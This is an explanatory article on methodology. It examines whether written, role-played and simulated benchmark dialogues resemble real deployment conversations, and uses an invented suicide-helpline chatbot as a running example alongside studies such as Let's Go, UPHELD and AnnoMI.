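# Testing whether expert-written benchmark dialogues resemble real-world conversations

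## Why benchmarks use written dialogues, and what resemblance means

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare language systems and to judge whether a system is ready for a job. When the job is conversation, the test items are usually whole or partial conversations, called benchmark dialogues. The system reads the exchange so far and then writes the next reply or labels something in the conversation, such as whether a patient is in danger.

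The obvious source of such items is deployment data, the records of conversations from real use of a system or service. Most benchmark builders cannot get or publish these records, so they write dialogues themselves or pay someone to write them. They then use scores on the written dialogues to estimate performance on real conversations. Whether those estimates are good depends partly on how closely the written dialogues resemble real ones. One common way to test the resemblance is to ask judges whether dialogues look real.

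In this example, whose details and figures are invented, a charity runs a helpline where people in distress type to a chatbot. The chatbot has to notice when someone is at risk of suicide and bring in a human. The logs are confidential, so the charity's counsellors write 200 dialogues to stand in for them. In 100 of these the person is at risk, and in the other 100 they are not. Developers test each new version of the chatbot on these dialogues.

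### Why builders write dialogues

Privacy is the most obvious reason benchmarks use written dialogues. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning note in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) that companies that run voice assistants rarely publish their large logs of real requests, because customers need privacy and the logs are worth money. Medical recordings are even harder to release. *PriMock57* (2022) uses staged doctor's appointments because releasing a real recording requires getting the patient's consent or removing identifying details, which is costly and especially difficult with audio.

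Real conversations are also hard to license, because someone who phoned a bank never agreed to appear in a public dataset. Written dialogues avoid this problem because a hired writer can sign over the rights. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional script writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and released the dialogues under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit.

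Written dialogues also help when the events being tested are rare. Suppose 2 in every 100 real helpline conversations involve a suicide risk. A random sample of 200 logs would contain about four of them, too few to tell a good detector from a poor one, and finding 100 would mean reading about 5,000 confidential conversations. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when testing chatbots on mental-health conversations in *K-Bench*. They designed 200 simulated cases, 160 of which involve an active risk such as suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse.

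Writing a dialogue also lets the writer decide the correct label. A counsellor who invents a caller with a suicide plan knows that the right answer is "at risk", while a reader of a real log has to infer it. Vowels and colleagues varied their cases along 122 variables, including the patient's history of risk and style of disclosure. This control is limited because readers see only what the patient reveals. When clinicians rated the severity of suicide risk in finished K-Bench transcripts, two clinicians gave the same rating 65.7% of the time.

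Before a system launches, there are no logs of its use. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* that the best datasets would come directly from the people who will use the system. But sampling from them is difficult before the system is in use, and even afterward it can miss small groups of users.

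### Who supplies the words

Expert-written dialogue comes from someone with professional knowledge of the setting, who may write it or act it out. Physicians wrote the conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. For *PriMock57*, 7 clinicians held consultations with 57 actors, each of whom had a card giving the patient's background and symptoms. In role-play like this, only the doctor's half of the conversation is expert work. Subasic and colleagues hired people from fields such as novel writing, education and copywriting, so the writers were experts in dialogue but not necessarily in its settings, such as a gym or a help desk.

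Paid online workers write crowd-written dialogue by following instructions. In MultiWOZ, a collection of booking conversations from 2018, one worker plays the customer, using a list of requirements for a hotel or restaurant. A simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the human side. K-Bench uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the patient in a new conversation with each model tested, so the conversations differ even though the cases are the same.

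Some logs of real conversations are public, mostly where the conversations were already online. *MedDialog* (2020) gathers 257,454 English consultations from two medical websites, along with more than a million in Chinese.

*Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated most of the 5,000 conversations in the original HealthBench from types of situation that physicians had listed. The physicians also wrote the criteria for scoring the replies. Because 262 physicians worked on the benchmark, it is easy to assume that they wrote the conversations too.

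### Construct validity and ecological validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe it as how far a benchmark score supports claims about the ability being tested. Validity is then a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, a view that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces to the psychologist Samuel Messick. For example, scores on the counsellors' 200 dialogues might support the claim that one version of the chatbot detects risk better than the last, but not the claim that it misses only 5% of callers in danger.

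Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. The helpline benchmark would have this problem if the counsellors wrote no callers who hint at a plan without stating it. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than that ability. If every at-risk caller in the set used the word "hopeless", a chatbot could score well by reacting to that word.

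Large claims can rest on such scores. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians' written answers scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported the result with the warning that benchmark scores do not necessarily carry over to clinical practice.

Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's materials and conditions match those of real use. In 2020, De Vries and colleagues criticised research on language user interfaces, programs that people instruct in ordinary language, mainly for lacking ecological validity. They argued that builders of recent benchmarks had sacrificed naturalness to collect more data, so progress on the benchmarks might never lead to a useful product. Their ideal procedure starts with people who would benefit from such an interface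 for a particular task. Researchers record those people doing the task while a human "wizard" plays the part of the machine that does not exist yet, train a model on the recordings, and have the same kind of people judge the result. De Vries and colleagues found that benchmarks commonly departed from this procedure by using computer-generated language, artificial tasks, participants who were not prospective users, scripts that steered the conversation, or a limit of one question per user.

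Their most telling case involves single questions about pictures. The VQA dataset has more than 750,000 of them, and its creators cited helping visually impaired people as one motive. Sighted crowd workers wrote the questions and were told to stump a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people about photographs they had taken themselves. Those questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete. Of these, 21% required reading text in the picture, and many could not be answered because the photograph was poor. Models built for VQA performed poorly on them. The choice of people who supply the test items can therefore change what a model has to do. However, the photographs differed as well as the questions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the wording.

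*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) argues that psychologists seldom state which definition of ecological validity they use or what criteria they judged it by. It recommends naming the particular context of interest instead of "the real world". For the helpline, that context might be this chatbot's conversations with its own callers over the past year.

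### Realism and representativeness

Holleman and colleagues also trace a confusion about the term "ecological validity" that matters for dialogues. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it to mean only the correlation between a sensory cue and the object it signals. Later writers merged it with his separate proposal for "representative design". Brunswik had noticed that experimenters sample people carefully so they can generalise to a population, but hand-pick the situations they put those people in. *Keep it real* describes this as a double standard. He wanted researchers to sample situations too, in proportion to how often they occur in the environment.

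Calling benchmark dialogues "realistic" can mean two things. It can mean that each dialogue could have come from real use (realism), or that the whole set has the mix and frequencies found in deployment data (representativeness). A judge can assess realism one dialogue at a time, but not representativeness, which is a property of the whole set.

Even realistic dialogues can give misleading results if risk is more common in the benchmark than in real conversations. Suppose all 200 of the helpline's dialogues are realistic, and the chatbot raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 callers at risk and 5 of the 100 others. Of its 95 alarms, 90 are correct, or 95%. At the same rates, in 10,000 real conversations of which 200 involve a risk, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones. Only 27% of its 670 alarms would be correct. If the charity knows how common risk is in its logs, it can calculate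 this correction, but reweighting can't fix unrealistic dialogues.

MultiWOZ has a similar gap. De Vries and colleagues point out that its scripts allow at most two attempts at finding a suitable hotel. Any one of these short searches could have happened, but a collection without long searches does not match how people book hotels. Using real text does not guarantee resemblance either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) credits the benchmark Arena-Hard with ecological realism because its prompts come from real users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. However, Arena-Hard's builders filtered those prompts, and the site's visitors are a different group from people who call a helpline.

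Truong and colleagues make a similar distinction when they assess test sets. They divide realism into content (would real users bring this situation to the system?) and style (would they phrase it this way?), and they treat coverage and diversity separately. Coverage is weaker than representativeness because, in their experiments, a set gets the maximum coverage score once every planned combination of people, behaviours and assumptions appears at least once, regardless of how common each combination is in practice.

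Their case study also shows that "realistic" can describe either the event in a prompt or the conversation about it. Six school social workers read model-generated prompts about classroom incidents. They generally recognised the incidents from their own work, but several said they would not take some of them to a chatbot, such as a teacher's failure to help a child open a snack bag. A realism judgment, which is a judge's answer to whether a dialogue looks as if it came from real use, therefore has to concern the conversation and not just the event.

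### How often benchmarks resemble real use

Bean and colleagues give the broadest figures, though these cover all kinds of language-model benchmarks, not only dialogues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used a keyword search, an automatic screen and a manual check to narrow them to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then coded the papers using a questionnaire.

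Builders handcrafted at least some test items in 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused items from existing benchmarks in 42.6%, and generated items with language models in 31.2%. These shares overlap because only a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source.

The benchmarks also differed in whether their tasks were ones a person would really use a model for. Fewer than 10% used a complete real-world task. Partly real tasks appeared in 32.3%, and tasks that only represent real ones, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%. The largest group, 40.7%, used tasks constructed for the test, such as reading a fictional conversation and answering questions about what the speakers believe.

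Few papers had checked the resemblance. The reviewers recorded whether a paper compared its results with results from a more realistic setting, and they entered "no" 308 times and "yes" 23 times. In another 119 cases they recorded that the benchmark was itself realistic. The review's headline figure, that about 31% of papers made such a comparison, appears to count these 119 cases along with the 23 "yes" entries.

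These shares are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers, both experts in machine learning, independently coded a random 46 of the papers. They agreed on the question about real use 31.7% of the time, the lowest rate among the 30 items. The chance-corrected score that Bean and colleagues report implies five possible answers, so random answers would have matched 20% of the time. The next lowest rate, 37.8%, was for how the test items had been sampled from the population they represent. The reviewers agreed far more often, 95% of the time, on whether the task looked like a reasonable measure of the ability.

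The question was also about tasks rather than text. A reviewer could fairly call the helpline benchmark realistic because people type to helpline chatbots, without considering whether any caller writes the way the counsellors do.

### The steps of a realism check

Checking the text itself requires a reference set of real conversations, and the choice of that set limits what the check can show. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real voice conversations between users and a chatbot named Amanda, and found substantial overlap in language. But the studies that produced those conversations had excluded users who presented with risk. The comparison therefore covers only the simulated patients without risk, and does not test the 160 cases that are the benchmark's main purpose.

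The next step is to choose judges. Counsellors know what callers tend to say, and people who have used the helpline know how they themselves typed at the time. It also matters whether the judges helped to create the material they are judging. In the study by Truong and colleagues, three of the six social workers who judged the prompts had helped to refine the template behind half of them.

Small changes in the question judges are asked alter what their answers mean. Proofreaders checked the Upwork dialogues for coherence and naturalness. A real log full of typing errors and abandoned sentences might fail that check, and a polished dialogue that no customer would produce might pass. For the helpline, "Could this conversation appear in our logs?" tests resemblance more directly.

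After collecting the answers, the charity measures how much the judges agree. If two counsellors label the same dialogues and agree about as often as they would by guessing, their labels are weak evidence about the dialogues.

The last step is to decide how large a difference from the real logs the charity will accept, and whether dialogues that fail will go back to the counsellors for rewriting or be removed from the set. Preferably, the rule for both is fixed before anyone has seen the answers.

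## How written and role-played dialogues depart from real ones

A counsellor who writes a helpline dialogue is following instructions to produce a usable test item, and knows from the start whether the fictional caller is at risk. A real caller wants help and does not know how the conversation will go. These differences shape the text even when the counsellor knows callers well. Most of the evidence comes from crowd workers and paid volunteers rather than experts, so some of it applies to the counsellors only by analogy.

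### What changes when someone invents the conversation

Writers with no real need for information have to make up their questions instead of asking about something they lack. For Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases, with instructions to cover set patterns in the query language SQL. De Vries and colleagues point out that the students did not want the information and that some of their questions are nearly literal translations of a database query. One asks for the customers who bought "product 'food' at least once", wording that a shopkeeper would be unlikely to use.

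Writers who already know the answer tend to put hints of it in the question. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) compared questions from search engines with questions whose writers knew the answers. One search engine user asked what metal has the highest melting point. For SQuAD, a benchmark built on Wikipedia paragraphs, a crowd worker who could see the paragraph and the answer asked which "other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide". Questions like this tend to repeat the paragraph's wording, so a program can find the answer by matching words. Lee and colleagues tested two search methods and found that which one performed better depended on the kind of question.

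*TyDi QA* (2020), a collection of questions in many languages, avoided much of this by having people write questions before seeing any answer. A counsellor asked to write the part of a caller at risk cannot do the same, because the counsellor already knows the label. The counsellor may therefore have the caller disclose a plan earlier or more plainly than real callers do.

Writers also borrow wording from their instructions. In MultiWOZ, a set of crowd-written booking conversations, one worker's card described a restaurant that served Chinese food and was in the south. The worker typed "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues think most people would just say "Chinese restaurant". The cards also shaped the course of the conversations. Customers always finish one reservation before starting the next, so nobody reconsiders a restaurant after seeing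 the train times.

People typing to get an answer write less carefully than people composing a test item. In a 1983 experiment that de Vries and colleagues describe, people questioned a simulated sales assistant about computer equipment. After asking for the largest disk under $40,000, one user typed "The largest under $50 000?", leaving the assistant to infer that they still meant a disk. Users tended to write in fragments even when the instructions told them to make each question self-contained.

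Real users leave out context as well. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 requests that people typed to coding assistants with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of programming tasks. Of the real requests, 88% gave only sparse information, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. Many of the other benchmark statements included steps for reproducing the fault or details of the software in use, and the benchmark text was much more formal. However, the Verified statements began as public reports that programmers wrote for one another, so the comparison is not purely between real and invented text. Someone reporting a fault to strangers has more reason to explain it fully.

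*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists how much information users give per turn as one way simulated users can differ from people. It links this to the linguistic principle that speakers put in no more joint effort than understanding requires. A real user can start with a few words and wait for a question, but a writer who knows the whole story may put it all in the opening message, so the system under test never has to ask for details.

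People acting a part also tend to adjust their behaviour to suit the exercise. *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk* (Stokoe, 2013) compared the openings of real British police interviews with those of role-played training interviews. The officers did broadly the same things in both, such as identifying who was present. In the role-plays, they made these actions more elaborate or exaggerated so that an assessor could see them, and some actions occurred only there. Police record both kinds of interview, so the recording alone does not explain the difference. The finding is especially relevant to dialogues that clinicians or counsellors act out, because the officers were following official guidelines for their own job.

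### The Let's Go bus line

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) directly measured what changes when people act out a need. It compared calls from the public with calls from paid subjects to the same version of Let's Go, an automated telephone line that gave bus times in Pittsburgh when the transport authority's operators were off duty.

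Ai and colleagues surveyed 15 earlier papers and followed the usual practice for such experiments. They recruited 39 native speakers of American English from the University of Pittsburgh, 19 women and 20 men, who called from a landline in a laboratory. Each subject had two minutes of practice and then three tasks, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 pm. The tasks used maps for places and pictures for times, to avoid influencing the subjects' language. Subjects received the same pay whether or not they finished a task. The researchers excluded calls in which a subject completed more than one task, which left 102 dialogues. They compared these with 200 calls from the public, 90 made on two weekdays and 110 over a weekend.

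The weekday and weekend calls did not differ significantly on any measure, so ordinary variation between days is unlikely to explain the differences between subjects and real callers.

| Measure | Recruited subjects compared with real callers |
|---|---|
| Turns per call | More |
| Words per turn | More |
| Speaking rate | Faster |
| Interruptions of the system | Fewer |
| Requests for help | Fewer |
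| Use of the telephone keypad | Less |
| Yes-or-no answers | More |
| Caller actions the system could not classify | Fewer |
| Caller's actions relative to the system's | Fewer |
| Caller giving information | No significant difference |
| System asking for information | No significant difference |
| System confirming what it heard | No significant difference |
| Turns the speech recogniser rejected | No significant difference |

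Subjects completed 80.7% of their tasks, compared with 67% for real callers. A task counted as complete if the system gathered enough information to search the timetable and told the caller the result, which could be that the system did not cover the route. The subjects' rate was higher even though one of their three tasks required changing buses, which the system did not explicitly handle. Ai and colleagues do not say whether the difference is statistically significant.

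The researchers suggest that subjects were more patient and tried harder than real callers, who may have been out in the street and worried about missing a bus. At the start of the calls, 20% of real callers' utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the subjects'.

Real callers and subjects also wanted different things. Most real callers answered the opening question, "What can I do for you?", with a bus route number. Many already knew their route and only wanted to know when the bus came. Subjects often began with a departure point or a destination, which their tasks had given them. Presenting the tasks as maps kept the researchers' wording out of the calls, but the tasks still reflected the researchers' assumptions about why people call a bus line.

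Ai and colleagues conclude that the two sets of dialogues had a similar structure. The sets were similar in how often callers gave information and how often the system requested or confirmed it, but they differed in yes-or-no answers and in the balance of actions between caller and system. Role-played calls like these might be good enough for checking whether a system asks for the right details, but they would be a poor test of how it handles interruptions.

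The study cannot separate the causes, because the subjects differed from the real callers in who they were, where they called from and what they stood to gain. It also understates how far written dialogues could depart from real ones, since the subjects still talked to the real system in their own words.

### Clues that give away the label

Written test items can contain clues to their own answers. An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from how people wrote or labelled the text and is absent from the real task. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build a collection called SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false.

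Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the new sentences without the captions. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a caption without seeing the caption, so the classifier should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI. The classifier was right 67% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied sources, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

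The clues came from shortcuts that workers took. To write a false sentence, they often added "no" or "nobody", or said that someone was sleeping. To write a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions probably encouraged this. Their example began with two dogs running through a field, and the true sentence was "There are animals outdoors." In the sentence that might be true, the dogs were running "to catch a stick", and many workers likewise added a purpose when they wrote sentences of this kind. Length was also a clue, because sentences that might be true tended to be longer than true ones.

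Each of these sentences is acceptable by itself, so a judge who reads items one at a time would find nothing wrong. The clues are also hard to remove afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues note that if a dataset builder deletes every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not false.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers that saw only the new sentences reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' text, compared with 72% for similar classifiers on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tries to correct for the clues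 by giving less weight during training to examples where they are strong. This added only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on SNLI, though the clues still help a model on that test.

Counsellors who write dialogues for 100 callers at risk and 100 not at risk also start from the label, so they could introduce similar clues. Checking for these clues would be harder than in SNLI because a caller's words should reveal risk, whereas the new sentence in SNLI should reveal nothing about the label on its own. The charity would need real logs to tell which clues callers give and which the counsellors invented.

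### Writers with a recognisable style

Dataset builders often rely on a few productive writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) used BERT, a strong language model at the time, to study three crowd-written datasets in which a few workers had produced most of the items. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

Telling the model who wrote each item raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. A 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, could have been due to chance.

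The model could also recognise some writers from their text. The researchers scored this with F1, which drops with both missed and mistaken identifications and equals 1 when there are none. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, the scores ran from 0.76 to 0.91. In MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 items, scores stayed below 0.5.

The largest effect came from testing the model on writers whose work was absent from its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of new writers, by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size. Results on the other two collections were mixed.

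New writers might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held back the items of each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of those items into the training set. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points. The model had therefore struggled mainly because it had not seen the writer's language, rather than because the questions were especially hard. On MultiNLI, accuracy changed only slightly.

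Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for training and test items. The charity should follow this advice if its developers train the chatbot on practice dialogues, because a chatbot trained on writing by the counsellors who wrote the test may score well partly because it has learned their habits. If the chatbot never trains on the counsellors' writing, it gains no such advantage, but the test still contains only callers imagined by a few people.

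### Crowd paraphrases and real questions

Rewording was once a popular way to produce training data for programs that turn questions into database queries. In a method called Overnight, a program generated formal queries, each with a clumsy English version that crowd workers then reworded. In *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, Herzig and Berant (2019) compared these rewordings with questions from two existing research collections that stood in for real use, GeoQuery (questions about US geography) and Scholar (questions about academic papers).

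One clumsy version was "river that traverses california and that has the largest length". A worker changed it to "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" The matching question in GeoQuery was "What is the longest river in California?"

The program had also generated the wrong mix of questions. Negation, as in "state with no rivers", appeared in 55% of its geography examples but only 1% of GeoQuery's. To measure the effect of wording alone, Herzig and Berant kept the mix the same by starting from the queries behind the GeoQuery and Scholar questions. Twelve graduate students in language processing then paraphrased the clumsy English for these queries, with instructions to change the wording significantly. A parser trained on their paraphrases was still about 9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the original questions. Training on crowd paraphrases with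 the wrong mix gave an average accuracy of 51.3%, compared with 84.9% for the original questions.

To address this, they kept the users' wording and instead had workers read each original question and choose the machine-generated sentence that meant the same thing. Average accuracy rose to 70.6%, and the work cost $155 instead of $515. The method requires real questions, but the people who label them do not have to imitate users. A charity that cannot send its logs to outsiders could still have its own counsellors label them.

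Researchers have found similar gaps when a language model plays the user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and found that they behaved very differently from real users. The simulators missed some patterns in real users' behaviour and added others that real users did not show.

### UPHELD and its professional script writers

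Subasic and colleagues tried to make the dialogues in their benchmark, UPHELD, natural by hiring better writers, in this case script writers from Upwork, and giving them more freedom. The writers received short scenario descriptions, such as a gym owner helping a client choose a personal trainer, and guidelines on style and the type of user to portray. Their instructions were to write casually, make the dialogues fairly long and exploratory, and avoid a scripted or linear course. They could end a conversation wherever it came to a natural stop.

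This avoids some of MultiWOZ's problems, since no card listed the user's exact requirements. But a writer trying to sound casual may not sound like a customer who just wants to cancel a subscription.

Some of the dialogues are messy. In one, the user wants to make an Italian pizza that is not a pizza, and adds "I'd like to use inedible ingredients, as long as they're Italian." In another, the user types a string of ones and zeros. People do tease chatbots, but only logs of real conversations could show how often and whether they do it like this.

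Two or three professionals typically reviewed each dialogue, and the team revised or removed any that were poor, inconsistent or repetitive. Real customers repeat and contradict themselves, so this step may have made the dialogues less like deployment data.

Subasic and colleagues claim that UPHELD's dialogues have a realistic number of turns and that the scenarios are representative of what a chat agent might encounter with customers. User researchers at the company checked the scenarios. The evidence for the number of turns is a comparison with other datasets. UPHELD's conversations average about 11 turns, while datasets that people wrote or spoke average 9.3. But several of those datasets, such as Persona-Chat, were themselves written by crowdworkers. In the same comparison, conversations from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public try out chatbots, average only 1.2 turns.

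The study does not compare UPHELD's dialogues with deployment data. Proofreaders checked the dialogues for naturalness without real conversations to compare them against, so the claim of realism remains untested.

The size of the set is also unclear. The paper gives more than 30,000 written turns in one place and more than 10,000 in another, and the conference abstract also gives more than 10,000. The statistics section reports 9,203 turns in 800 conversations, apparently including some from existing datasets, and the comparison with other benchmarks lists 53 conversations. The paper does not give the size of its panel of writers, so readers cannot tell how much a few writers' habits might matter.

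Those habits could affect one of the main results. Annotators compared each model's reply with the script writer's reply, and the style question asked whether both seemed to come from the same person. Training a Llama model on other UPHELD conversations raised its content and style scores by about 40%. Subasic and colleagues take this as evidence that the dialogues can teach a model to converse better. The model may also have learned how these writers write, as BERT did in the experiments by Geva and colleagues. The UPHELD team kept training and test conversations apart, but does not report using different writers for each set.

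### What expert writing does well

Expert writers can get the content right. A counsellor knows how to reply well to a caller in danger, and can write a conversation in which the right response is clear. Crowd workers may not know the subject or even do the writing themselves. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers on one summarising task had probably used a language model. The advantage of experts depends on having the right kind. Subasic and colleagues describe their writers as experts at the tasks, but skill in writing dialogue would not qualify someone to write a suicide-risk assessment.

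Writers can also choose situations in which most good replies say the same thing, which makes scoring easier. To test this, Subasic and colleagues had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 UPHELD conversations. The two replies had similar content 93% of the time, compared with 74% for 100 open-ended questions. GPT-4o wrote the open-ended questions, produced all the replies and judged whether they matched, so the result may reflect how GPT-4o behaves more than how much good replies vary.

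A stronger argument for written dialogues is that their writers can include as many rare cases as a test needs. Only a handful of GeoQuery's 880 questions contain negation. The excess of negation in the Overnight data made it poor for training, but testing whether a program understands "no rivers" requires plenty of such questions. Similarly, counsellors can write as many dialogues as they like in which callers hint at a plan, deny it when asked, or get in touch about a friend.

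Written dialogues avoid most, but not all, of the privacy problems of releasing real logs. A counsellor could reuse a memorable detail from a real caller, so the charity should have someone check for this before publication.

De Vries and colleagues recommend that builders who can get some real conversations use them for testing first and train on less natural data, because a test needs far fewer examples. The charity could keep a few dozen logs as a private test set and use the counsellors' dialogues for the dangerous cases that such a small set would not include.

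## Asking experts whether a dialogue is plausible

The simplest realism check is to show benchmark dialogues to experts and ask whether they are plausible. A counsellor who has spoken with thousands of callers, for example, can often tell when a fictional caller sounds wrong. The experts judge from memory, so the check doesn't require access to confidential logs.

For the helpline, the charity might pick 20 of the 100 at-risk dialogues at random and 20 of the 100 others. It recruits five counsellors who did not help write the dialogues. Each counsellor reads all 40 and answers one question about each, either with a yes or no answer or with a rating from 1 ("not at all plausible") to 5 ("completely plausible"). The charity reports the share of yes answers or the average rating.

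An average score can hide implausible dialogues. An average of 4 could mean that every dialogue scored 4, or that 30 scored 5 and 10 scored 1. In the second case, a quarter of the sample is implausible. If those ten were all from the at-risk group, half of that group's 20 dialogues would be implausible, and the charity needs that group most. Reporting the two groups separately, with a count of low scores, would reveal this.

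### How the wording changes the answer

The questions "Could this occur?", "Is this typical?" and "Is this real?" sound similar, but each tests a different claim. Suppose a counsellor writes a dialogue in which a caller reveals a suicide plan while asking for help with a tax form. The dialogue is not real, because the counsellor wrote it, but a colleague who once took a call like that would say that it could occur. The colleague would not say that it is typical.

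"Could this occur?" is the easiest test to pass. One remembered call is enough for a yes, and so is a good imagination.

Judges need to know what most callers are like to answer "Is this typical?" Rare cases would score poorly on it, even though they are one of the main reasons for writing dialogues. Passing also doesn't show that a set of dialogues is representative, since 200 copies of the most ordinary call would all pass.

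The question "Is this real?" has a correct answer because it is about where the text came from. If the judges know that every dialogue was written for the benchmark, the answer is always no, so the question is only useful in studies that include real dialogues.

Small differences in wording can change the scores. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), a language model played patients with alcohol problems in sessions with AI therapists. Six psychology professionals and three graduate students each reviewed three or four of the transcripts, 30 in total. For each transcript, they rated their agreement with a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

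| Statement about the simulated patient | Average |
|---|---|
| Responded in a natural, human-like manner | 4.00 |
| Accurately represented its persona and diagnoses | 3.93 |
| Felt authentic | 3.63 |
| Was clinically realistic | 3.57 |
| Could be mistaken for a real patient | 3.47 |

With nine evaluators, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a study that reported only the first statement would look better than one that reported only the last. The study's overall score of 3.77 includes a statement about the patient's life between sessions, which scored 4.27. Without that statement, the average would be 3.70. The evaluators had read a description of each patient and a record of its simulated thoughts, so they were not judging the dialogue alone.

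Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked clinicians to rate the realism of conversations from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk in which language models play the users. The clinicians read 90 whole conversations and rated separately how realistic the user was as someone with mental-health concerns and how realistic the user's way of communicating was. The first rating averaged 3.43 out of 5 and the second averaged 2.89. The second average varied from 2.52 to 3.21 depending on which model played the user. Some clinicians remarked that the users tended to repeat themselves.

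An earlier check was more favourable. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians who read a small set of early conversations generally found the simulated users "highly realistic". The new questions may explain the lower scores, but the simulated users may also have changed between the two checks.

Bentley and colleagues also left out the realism ratings of one of their six clinicians, who had helped to write the user profiles.

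### The AnnoMI survey

AnnoMI contains 133 conversations transcribed from videos on YouTube and Vimeo. The videos demonstrate motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing a habit such as smoking. Most of the videos come from professional therapists and from organisations that work on problems such as drug use. The counselling is good in 110 conversations and deliberately poor in the other 23.

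In *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023) built the dataset and recruited ten therapists experienced in motivational interviewing to label what the therapist and client were doing in each line. After the labelling, they asked the ten whether the dialogues resembled real-world motivational interviewing.

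Six experts replied. Five (83%) agreed or somewhat agreed that the dialogues overall reflect real practice, and five said the same of the therapists' lines. Four (66%) said so of the clients' lines. Wu and colleagues conclude that this "clear majority" shows that AnnoMI "sufficiently captures" the characteristics of real sessions.

The survey is too small to support that conclusion. Only six of the ten people replied, so one changed answer would move either percentage by 17 points. The missing replies add more uncertainty: depending on how those four people would have answered, between five and nine of the ten would have accepted the dialogues overall, and between four and eight would have accepted the clients.

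Each person also gave one overall impression instead of rating each dialogue. "Somewhat agree" could mean that most of the dialogues were convincing and a few were not, or that all of them were slightly unconvincing. Individual ratings would have distinguished these cases and identified which dialogues to remove. They would also have shown whether the 23 poor sessions, in which a professional pretends to be bad at the job, seemed as real as the others.

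The respondents had also vouched for the collection without reading all of it. Each therapist labelled 19 or 20 transcripts, of which seven were given to all ten therapists and the rest to that therapist alone. Together, the six who replied had therefore read at most 85 of the 133 conversations, leaving at least 48 that none of them had read.

The figure for clients is lower because of one person's answer, so it is weak evidence by itself. But one would expect it to be lower, because a therapist in a demonstration is doing a familiar job, while the client has to behave in a way that suits the lesson. This may matter little to someone who uses AnnoMI to study what therapists do, but it would matter a great deal for the helpline, because the chatbot has to understand what callers say.

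Finally, the respondents had only their memories of practice to compare the dialogues with. Wu and colleagues leave a comparison with real sessions to future work, but they note that the videos average seven minutes, shorter than a usual counselling session. Individual lines can therefore sound right even if the conversation as a whole is unlike a real session.

### SIM-VAIL and ratings of single messages

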